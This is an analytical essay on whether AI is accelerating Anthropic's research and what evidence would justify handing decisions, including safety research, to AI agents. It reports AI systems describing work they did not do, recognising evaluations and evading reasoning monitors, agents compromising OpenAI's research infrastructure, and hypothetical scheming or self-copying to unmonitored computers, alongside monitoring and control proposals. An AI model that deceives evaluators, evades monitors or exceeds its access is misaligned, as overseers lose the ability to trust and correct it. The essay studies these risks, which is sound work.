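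Two more conditions require judgment. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Much of the evidence available in the first half of 2026 was about productivity.

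### Surveys and lines of code

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. In May, METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, which the second route to the threshold covers. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed that the risk was very low because later evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do R&D in key domains.

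In a March survey, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that AI had quadrupled their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without them. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. People can even misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a 2025 experiment by METR, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, partly because they were new to the tools.

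Records of code avoid the problem of self-report. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR used the figure to estimate how much more research each person was producing. The estimate is Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it. The simplest version uses a standard economic formula:

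U = M^β

M is the growth in code output, β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the growth in their total research output, or "researcher uplift". Kwa assumes that β is 50% and that AI helps only with code. U is then the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

Researchers also need computing power, so the company as a whole speeds up less than its staff do. Kwa cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the overall speed-up is roughly the researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55, if computing power doesn't change. Varying β shows how much depends on it:

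| Share of time spent coding before AI | Researcher uplift | Overall R&D speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 50% | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 60% | 3.48 | 1.99 |

The overall speed-up ranges from well below Anthropic's threshold to almost exactly at it, depending on a share of time that Kwa estimated by asking people what seemed reasonable.

Another assumption, how easily coding and other research work can substitute for each other, has little effect on the uplift estimate. Researchers whose coding becomes much faster will spend less time on it if substitution is hard, and most of their time on it if substitution is easy. Kwa tried a wide range between these cases, and the uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91. This is partly a coincidence, because the opposing effects nearly cancel out when code output grows about eightfold.

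The larger uncertainty is whether a line of code is worth as much as before. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and engineers may ask for tools they would not have written by hand. If AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long as hand-written code, real output has grown only 4.4-fold. Kwa takes the 1.83 figure from METR's 2025 experiment and calls it "sketchy". With 4.4-fold growth, the uplift is between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code most.

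Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of 2.5, which Greenblatt's formula converts to an overall speed-up of about 1.7. That is below the threshold, but closer than Anthropic suggested in April, when it said it was "well short" of a doubling caused by AI.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. But according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

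METR also made a broader assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as data on training, computing power, headcount and code. They held about 15 interviews. The main measurement in METR's public report, which thezvi quotes at length, is that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

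The interval excludes 1, so chance variation is a poor explanation for the faster growth. But it includes 2, so the measurement can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for the chance that the index is a poor guide to capability.

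Including unreleased models changed the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three models that finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimate was 1.7 before METR added data from new internal models. Thezvi thinks someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace. People outside the company could not have ruled this out from public scores.

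METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and its contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than a doubling, but Anthropic's policy requires automation to explain only a substantial part of a doubling, not all of it.

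It is harder to tell what caused the acceleration than to measure the rate of progress, because several things changed at once. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Interviewees said that AI mostly helps researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions. The timing is also consistent with AI playing a part, since the acceleration seems to start around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, as Luisa Rodriguez pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

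In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence. If staff really were 12 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula would give a 3.9-fold overall speed-up, about twice what the index shows.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted parts of it, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the forecasts for future models and most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR says that it saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but that it isn't confident because its view changed several times during the assessment. The redacted report doesn't explain why METR's view changed.

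ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and that the information is commercially sensitive. The first reason is serious if faster progress is dangerous. But both reasons apply most strongly to the evidence that would best show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, so a policy that depends on this measurement will often depend on unpublished evidence.

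### Could something else explain the line?

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually produce a one-off jump in ability. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the past year. If 5 of the 19 came from a one-off jump, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old pace. Ord's estimate from the real data is also about 1.4 times the old pace.

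Epoch AI's best-fitting description of 2024 allowed for a jump as well as a change of slope, so the idea of a jump is reasonable. But earlier models also came from increasingly large training runs, so a fair comparison would remove their jumps too. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the scores are only the part left unredacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason to trust METR's judgment, but Ord and other outsiders cannot examine the evidence themselves.

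Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies. Rodriguez reports that its speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models instead of its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic might have started from behind, or that its earlier models were less well tuned to the tests. Either would make the baseline unusually low and the ratio too high. Epoch AI's public index gives this some support, because the leading models across all companies have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. But the index leaves out unreleased models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

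If catching up explains much of the increase, the increase should fade now that Anthropic's models are at the front. Another year of scores would help settle this, but much more progress would have happened by then.

Even with faster growth in training compute ruled out, more staff, better data, a research breakthrough or more computing power for experiments could have contributed to the acceleration. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. That is plausible for a single event, but an input that keeps growing faster could sustain the acceleration. METR, which had data on headcount, guessed that AI caused 80% of the speed-up and other factors caused the rest.

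The most important limit, which METR raised and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, is that the acceleration might apply only to work that a program or a language model can grade. Epoch AI gave the same warning about the 2024 acceleration.

The index could also understate progress. METR found signs that real-world impact had sometimes grown faster than scores. In mathematics, for example, scores have not sped up much, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Changing the statistical method, the benchmarks or the models included left almost every estimate near a doubling, but reanalysing these scores cannot establish how well they represent work outside the tests.

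### Acting on a factor of 2

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 9 November, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The two statements are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

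Much of this disagreement comes from using a sharp cutoff with an imprecise measurement. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, although the first would call for immediate preparation and the second might not. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval extending to 2.8, a rule that Anthropic should act when its best estimate reaches 2 would not have applied, but a rule that it should act when it can no longer rule out 2 would have. The policy could avoid some of this difficulty by requiring Anthropic to publish the estimate with its interval and to adopt some safeguards at lower values, such as 1.5.

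Waiting for certainty is risky because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them. In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened. It relied on the words "or expect" in the policy to act sooner. But outsiders can't check the forecasts behind such a decision. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't name any particular future models in the filing or give the size or timing of the acceleration it expects.

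Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself stop development. At this stage, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. These safeguards take time to build, so if Anthropic is late to decide that the threshold has been met, faster research goes ahead without them. Deciding early costs money and slows research somewhat. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those on its own.

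The company with the code-reviewing agent would need to decide how to treat uncertainty too. Suppose it plans to stop human review once fewer than 0.5% of merges have a serious fault. A careful audit of 1,000 merges finds four, a rate of 0.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1%. The company can stop reviewing if it goes by the best estimate, but if it waits until the whole interval is below 0.5%, an audit of that size would have to find no serious faults.

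## What evidence would show that an AI system is ready to take over a decision?

The company's engineers can audit merges because they can eventually find out whether a change was faulty. Hurricane forecasts are even easier to check, since forecasters know within days where a storm went.

In the 2026 hurricane season up to 6 September, a Google DeepMind model predicted storm tracks more accurately than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* puts the advantage at up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead. The model and the center predicted storm strength about equally well. The center's forecasters use the model, but people still issue the official forecasts.

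This is unusually good evidence of capability. The model made its predictions before the storms moved, so it can't have memorised the answers. It was compared with the professionals who do the job, on the same storms, and errors were measured in miles, which leaves little room for lenient grading. On average, the forecasters would have done better by copying the model's track, although they couldn't have been sure of that in advance.

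But an average can hide a rare, terrible forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the official forecasts miss by 200 miles on each of 20 storms. The model misses by 140 miles on 19 of them and by 500 on the other. Its average miss is 158 miles, which is 21% better, but the center would regret relying on it if the 500-mile miss was for a storm that hit a city.

One season may not include such a storm. If the model handles one storm in 50 badly, a season of 15 storms has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The center updates its forecast for each storm every few hours, but these updates add less evidence than the same number of forecasts for different storms would, because a model that misjudges a storm will often do so several times in a row.

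Besides forecasting the track, the center decides where to issue warnings. An unnecessary warning wastes money and loses some public trust, while a missing one can lead to deaths. A 50-mile error in the track may therefore matter a great deal near a coast and hardly at all in the open ocean. Someone also has to explain each warning to local officials, correct it if it is wrong and answer for it afterwards, and a record of accuracy doesn't show who should do this.

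The center could hand over only part of the decision. For example, it could use the model's track by default and let forecasters change it, recording each change and the reason. After a few seasons, it could compare the changed tracks with the model's originals. If the changes made forecasts worse for ordinary storms but better for unusual ones, the center would know that its forecasters should concentrate on the unusual ones. Reviewing the model's tracks would also keep forecasters practised enough to notice when the model is wrong.

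### Reliability over many decisions

An AI system that is right 98% of the time sounds dependable, but it has only about a 13% chance of making 100 decisions without an error. If errors are independent, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is pⁿ, where p is the accuracy per decision:

| Accuracy per decision | Chance of 100 decisions without an error | Expected errors in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
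| 98% | 13% | 20 |
| 99% | 37% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.1 |

Errors are often not independent. Suppose a system handles 100 batches of 100 decisions, and gets every decision right in 98 batches and every decision wrong in the other two. Its accuracy is 98%, the same as if it made two errors in every batch. Which pattern is better depends on the decision. A company could probably undo two bad batches of spelling corrections, but 100 faulty security changes in one afternoon might be much worse than two a day for several weeks.

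*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reliability on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. The same five models could solve every group when allowed several attempts, so they had the capability but didn't always use it.

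Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on known weaknesses, and these figures shouldn't be read as error rates for easy questions in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is less of a concern for an agent that reviews code as text. The gap between single-try and consistent accuracy is still a useful warning, because a company that tried each question once would have seen only the higher figure.

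Agents do worse on longer jobs. The ShellBench benchmark gives them personal tasks in a setting that includes emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs for fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of the attempts that produced a generally correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40% of attempts. A test that checked only the final result would have missed some of these failures.

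The software around the model also affected the results. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one software environment and lost to it in another. One of Meta's models scored 56% in the first environment and 38% in the second. The company therefore needs to test the agent with the tools and permissions it will have at work, and test it again if those change.

A company can test an agent in a shadow trial, in which the agent records a verdict on every pull request while engineers continue to make the decisions. As a rule of thumb, if the agent makes no serious errors in n independent decisions, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. To establish a rate below 0.1%, the agent would need about 3,000 decisions without a serious error. At 200 decisions a week, that takes 15 weeks, and a single serious error would extend the trial to about 4,700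 decisions.

The company may never finish such a trial if it switches to a new model every two months. It could carry over some evidence from the old model, but then it has to assume the new one doesn't fail in new ways. A more practical approach is to hand over only changes that engineers can easily undo, because a shorter trial is enough for those.

### Clymer's two conditions

A shadow trial is much less useful when people can't tell which decisions were right, or find out too late. One such decision is whether a new AI model is safe enough to build. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has described what would justify leaving this kind of work to AI agents.

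Clymer expects people's influence to shrink gradually, with no obvious moment of handover. If agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, and each would take a person four hours, they do the daily work of 5,000 people. A researcher who still has to approve their work can't keep up, and would not notice if the agents faked a safety result. Clymer therefore treats the work as handed over once agents do most of the AI research and human oversight makes little difference to safety, even if people keep formal authority.

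According to Clymer, a handover improves safety if the AI agents are more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters for the task, and at least as trustworthy.

To check capability, researchers would work with the agents for several months to see whether they are more competent, reliable and wise than the staff, including when testers try hard to make the agents fail. Clymer also suggests removing a year of AI safety research from a model's training data and asking the model to rediscover the results. Researchers could then compare its answers with the known results, although rediscovering a result is probably easier than recognising which of today's unproven ideas is right.

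Trustworthiness is harder to verify. The agents must be about as safe as they appear and stay at least as safe as people would be until the work is finished. Clymer offers four arguments that a developer could combine to make this case.

The most direct argument is that the agents are roughly aligned, meaning that they try to do what people want. They needn't be perfect, since human researchers also want approval and don't always serve the public interest. The developer would have to show that the initial agents aren't faking good behaviour. Well-intentioned agents would then presumably try to stay that way, for instance by questioning one another and checking for signs of drift. This reasoning has to hold at every step, so small risks accumulate. If the agents have a 99% chance of preserving their good behaviour through each of 50 generations of successors, they have only a 61% chance of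 preserving it through all of them.

Another argument doesn't require the agents to be aligned. The developer could set up checks and balances that the agents can't break without coordinating secretly. Clymer compares this to an unpopular dictator who stays in power because opponents can't organise. The agents would keep testing the safeguards, and the tests should give warning before the safeguards fail. Clymer accepts the criticism that this approach is fragile and sees it as an extra layer of defence.

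While people are still in control, a developer could also have the agents research whether to hand over the decision. If the agents do the equivalent of several years of careful human work on this question, more work by people may add very little. People would check this by reading parts of the agents' logs, asking whether the agents considered a particular objection, and tracing the answer back to the evidence.

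Reading samples works well for common problems. If 1% of log sections contain a serious error, 300 randomly chosen sections have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if one section in a million contains sabotage, 300 random sections have only a 0.03% chance of including one. Clymer therefore wants automatic monitors to direct people to the most suspicious sections, and a team that inserts errors to see whether the process finds them.

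There is good reason to read agents' logs as well as their reports. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems prepared by specialists from US national laboratories. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the specialists' conditions. About 114 failed a research integrity check, most often because the system described work it had not done. Some papers contained figures that contradicted the system's logs.

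The exact count is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top performer, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality in only about two-thirds of cases. However, people can confirm for themselves that a paper contradicts a log.

Clymer's remaining argument is that a developer could use incentives, such as promising agents a share of the benefits of AI or rewarding them for catching one another's misbehaviour. This could help with misaligned agents, but only if they believe the promises and respond to rewards roughly as people do. The agents must also have different goals, because agents with the same goals could gain more by cooperating against the developer. We think this is the weakest of the four arguments, because a developer would need to know a lot about the agents' goals to rely on it, and those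 goals are in doubt.

### Greenblatt's case for handing over to weaker systems

Ryan Greenblatt's February 2026 essay for Redwood Research is mainly about a developer that has to hand over safety work to AI systems in a rush. Greenblatt thinks this would be hugely risky and would much prefer more time, but expects competition may not allow it.

His two main requirements are that the AI systems aren't "scheming" (pretending to be aligned while pursuing their own goals) and that they do good work even when nobody can check it. A system could meet the first requirement but fail the second, for example by producing plausible research without looking hard for its flaws.

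Greenblatt suggests aiming for systems that match top human experts in safety research, strategic judgment and the ability to reason well with little feedback. They don't have to be perfect, because part of their job would be to improve their own alignment and that of their successors. If they start out good enough, each generation should leave the next in a better position. Greenblatt calls the range of starting points where this works the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but not about how hard it is to reach.

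Greenblatt recommends handing decisions to AI systems only slightly above the minimum capability the work requires, even though more capable systems might make fewer mistakes. He thinks weaker systems are less likely to scheme. They are also easier to supervise on a given task, so developers have a better chance of training them to do what people want. If they still turn out to be misaligned, people are more likely to be able to recover, although he doesn't put much hope in this.

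Greenblatt thinks the extra speed of a stronger system matters less than it seems. Suppose people need three months to prepare a safe handover, and the work that follows would take people two years. A system that works 20 times as fast as people would finish that work in about five weeks, and one that works 500 times as fast would finish in a day and a half. With the preparation included, the second system takes just over three months instead of about 4.2, so it saves only about a quarter of the time despite being 25 times as fast.

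The time saved depends on how much work is left. If the remaining work would take people 20 years, the slower system would need a year and the faster one about two weeks. Greenblatt replies that the first systems can decide for themselves whether to hand over to more capable ones. They could study the question in ways that would take people a long time, and would not need people to check every step.

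A more serious difficulty is that the minimum may already be dangerously high. Some of the work offers very little data, so it might require systems that learn from a few examples as efficiently as top experts do. Such systems could also train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman at many other things. Greenblatt tentatively thinks this learning ability isn't necessary, but says it is unclear. He would try to lower the minimum by improving the specific skills safety work needs, such as reasoning about confusing concepts, without raising general capability more than necessary.

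Greenblatt would hand over to AI systems once his best guess is that doing so is better than the alternatives. This is a lower standard than Clymer's, which requires the agents to be at least as trustworthy as the people they replace. It also depends on circumstances outside the system. If a rival is about to build something more dangerous, a handover that was unjustified last month could become the least bad option, even though the evidence about the system hasn't changed. Greenblatt acknowledges that the handover might then be extremely risky.

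### Why good behaviour in tests may not carry over

Both proposals face the objection that an AI system may behave differently when the stakes are high. It might recognise tests and behave well in them to gain people's trust. Even a system with no such plan might encounter situations unlike any in the tests, with power it has never had.

Clymer answers that it would be strange for agents to change abruptly at handover unless they had been faking until then, so developers should concentrate on ruling out faking. He also agrees that people have much more experience with humans than with AI, and that the checks on AI should therefore be much stricter. His argument from checks and balances is meant to work even if the agents are badly misaligned.

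Greenblatt treats scheming as a separate problem that developers must deal with before they can rely on behavioural tests. They must also rule out other causes of misleading results, such as tampered training data or systems that behave differently when they notice they are being tested. After that, he thinks ordinary differences between tests and real use are unlikely to make the results highly misleading. The tests would still have to show that good performance on work people can check extends to work they can't.

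These answers are reasonable, but they depend on developers being able to tell whether a system is faking, which may be getting harder. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both findings make good test results less reassuring, though neither shows that the model schemes.

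A simple calculation shows how much recognition matters. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a system is deceptive. A deceptive system behaves well in every test it recognises and badly in every test it doesn't, while an honest one always behaves well. The system then passes 100 tests:

| Share of tests a deceptive system recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | Chance that the system is deceptive, given that it passed |
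|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| 99% | 37% | 4% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Passing 100 tests is overwhelming evidence of honesty if the system fails to recognize one test in ten as a test, but almost worthless if it fails to recognize only one in a thousand. Making a few tests that the system can't tell from real work may therefore be more valuable than adding hundreds of obvious ones.

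Even realistic tests could miss a system that waits for a rare opportunity, such as a chance to copy itself to computers that nobody monitors. To catch it, testers would have to offer one that looks both valuable and real. The hurricane model doesn't raise this worry, because a storm's path doesn't depend on whether anyone is testing the forecast and the model has nothing to gain from a bad forecast.

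### Can current systems judge work that is hard to check?

Even if they aren't deceptive, AI systems that take over safety research will need good judgment. For example, they would have to test their own successors, so METR's November 2026 finding that models designed no useful evaluations is especially relevant. Models' weakness at scoring philosophical arguments also matters, because that skill is close to the conceptual reasoning Greenblatt considers essential.

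The weight of the finding about evaluations depends on how many designs METR's staff graded. If they had graded 10 and found none useful, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 26%. If they had found none in 100, it would be below about 3%. Newsroom America gives a plausible reason for the weakness. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, but this method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI agents, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and said that much more work was needed to understand why.

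A benchmark called TASTE tests judgment about safety research more directly. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near 50%, the score expected from guessing, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below that.

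With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best model's result is at the edge of that range, and a score somewhat below 50% doesn't show that newer models have worse judgment. But models that had improved on almost every other kind of test showed no sign of improving on this one.

The order of the options can also distort this kind of test. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that swapping two candidates changes many models' answers. Each question in its benchmark therefore appears in both orders, and a model gets credit only if it is right both times. A model that always picks the first option, whatever the proposals contain, would score 50% if the two orders were averaged but zero under this rule.

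Agreement with experts isn't the same as good judgment, since experts can be wrong. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) compared models' preferences with the future work proposed in 19 machine-learning papers, without treating those proposals as correct. It separated cases where a model consistently preferred something else from cases where its choice was unstable. The models often had stable preferences of their own, including a tendency to favour scaling up a method or applying it more generally. Such a preference could be a useful second opinion or a bias, and the comparison alone can't show which.

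*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence that where AI research proposals differ from human ones, the differences are mostly weaknesses. Six models received the research literature as it stood in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with papers published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and methods to people but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Experts then reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals were closest to the real papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success, and those unlike any human paper did worst.

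The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because published papers exclude most of the ideas that people tried and abandoned. But if the models were finding good ideas that people had overlooked, their most unusual proposals should have done better. The gap in presentation was also small, so a weak plan may look almost as good as a strong one to anyone who has to approve AI research plans quickly.

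Running many copies of a model can improve its judgment only if the copies make different errors. If each of 13 judges is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 77% of the time, the same as the estimate for people on TASTE, but if the judges all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 60% of the time. Trehan and Chopra found signs that different models share some preferences, so even a panel of models from several companies would probably gain less than independent judges would.

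In a related task in *rTaste* (2026), agents read a new paper and proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments. On average, teams made up of copies of the same model didn't produce measurably better proposals than agents working alone. The agents were also worse at judging their proposals than at coming up with them.

A developer could use such agents to propose and run experiments while people choose which ones to pursue. Greenblatt allows for this kind of partial handover, in which people keep the strategic decisions until later systems are good enough to make them. But people's time then limits how fast the work can go, so a developer in a race will be tempted to let the agents choose the experiments too.

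## Can a single scale represent readiness?

A developer in a race could resist that temptation more easily if it set a rule in advance, such as letting only people choose experiments until the agents reach level 4 on a readiness scale. *CAGE-1* (2026) proposes such a scale for companies that use agents. At level 0, an agent runs only in an isolated test environment. At level 1, it can look up and summarise approved information, and at level 2, it can prepare actions for a person to approve. At level 3, it carries out limited actions within set bounds, and at level 4, it runs approved workflows under continuous monitoring and periodic review.

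The case for one scale is mostly practical. A board of directors can discuss "level 2" without studying a dozen metrics, analysts can plot and forecast a single number, and a contract or a law can refer to it. A fixed formula also makes it harder to pick whichever indicator looks best. Suppose a company tracks ten indicators that move randomly and independently, each with a 50% chance of rising in a given quarter. At least one will rise in 99.9% of quarters, so a manager can nearly always find good news, but the average of all ten will rise in only about half of quarters.

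Carmakers and regulators already use a scale like this to sort automated vehicles into levels, from no automation to full automation. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has its own set of categories. But Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who originated the idea of such levels, later cited NHTSA's categories as an example of levels that don't suit their context (Canellas and Haga, 2020).

### The ladder of 1978

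Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles. Their ladder has ten levels:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the job after the person has decided everything |
| 2 | Helps to work out the options |
| 3 | Suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
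| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if it judges that the person should know |
| 10 | Judges whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it |

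Engineers at the US Department of Defense later treated such levels as a development plan, with each level a milestone on the way to the next. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, rejected this in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It concluded that Sheridan's levels had only been a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment. A mission consists of many functions, some running at once, and people and computers can divide each one differently. For example, a drone might land itself while a person chooses what it photographs. The board also thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from how well people and computers work together, and that this led to brittle designs that needed extra staff to compensate.

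Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that autonomy has at least two dimensions: self-sufficiency, or how well a machine can take care of itself, and self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, because a failure would have been very expensive. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Since a machine can be high on one dimension and low on the other, it may have no clear place on a single scale.

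Mica Endsley and David Kaber, who study how people work with machines, defended levels of automation in 2018. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), they argued that levels give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning and offer a systematic way to study how automation affects people's workload, performance and awareness of what is going on. They also argued that levels can change during a task, and that designers have to choose some division of control anyway. The National Academies' committee considers the criticisms of levels refuted, but Endsley chaired the committee (*Human-AI Teaming*, prepublication copy, 2021), so its verdict adds little independent support.

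In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question the evidence from an analysis of 18 experiments, which found that the degree of automation predicts how people perform. Only four of the experiments used participants other than students. They looked at those four and added their own study of nuclear plant operators. They list 15 correlations between the degree of automation and an outcome such as performance or workload, and 12 of them are zero. A zero here usually means that an experiment found no statistically significant difference, and small experiments can miss real ones. Still, this evidence is a weak basis for predicting how professionals will perform in complex work.

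They also describe several airlines that began with rigid levels of cockpit automation and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in combinations that can't be ranked from least to most automated. Even supporters of levels want a broader model. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) describes a newer model by Endsley in which the level of automation is only one of several variables. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that Sheridan doubts that dividing work between people and machines can become a science.

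The airlines' problem also applies to AI agents. A company can separately allow or forbid an agent to read files, edit code, merge changes and deploy them to customers. These four permissions can be combined in 16 ways, but a five-step ladder can represent only five of them. Within an hour, an agent may also read freely, edit under light supervision and wait for approval to merge, so no single level describes the whole job.

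Other parts of the criticism are less convincing now. The Defense Science Board held that designers determine how independent an unmanned vehicle is, and worried that describing autonomy in levels encouraged fears that it would be unbounded. But developers train AI agents instead of specifying each behaviour, and OpenAI's agents have compromised the company's own research infrastructure, so the fear that agents will exceed their limits now has some basis. The complaint that levels give designers too little guidance also matters less to a company that only has to decide whether an agent may merge code without review.

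Endsley and Kaber's point about changing levels during a task applies more strongly to AI agents than to older machines, because software can apply a different permission to every action. Levels also remain a useful vocabulary, and both *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* and *Designing by Degree* build on them. But a level of automation describes how people and machines divide the work, while a readiness scale also implies that this division is justified, which the defence of levels does not establish.

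### When capability makes up for everything else

A readiness score needs to reflect what a system can do, whether it behaves as intended and how well people oversee it. Suppose an agent scores 60 for capability, 50 for trustworthiness and 70 for oversight, an average of 60. If a new model raises its capability to 90, the average rises to 70, even though people have no new reason to trust the agent and are no better at supervising it. In practice, capability would probably dominate even more, because most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

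Better oversight can reasonably make up for some loss of reliability, as long as the share of errors that people miss falls in proportion. If 1% of an agent's decisions are wrong and people catch 90% of the errors in time, one decision in 1,000 does damage. The result is the same if 2% are wrong and people catch 95%. Oversight can't compensate in this way if the agent hides its errors, because people then catch fewer of them however much time they spend checking.

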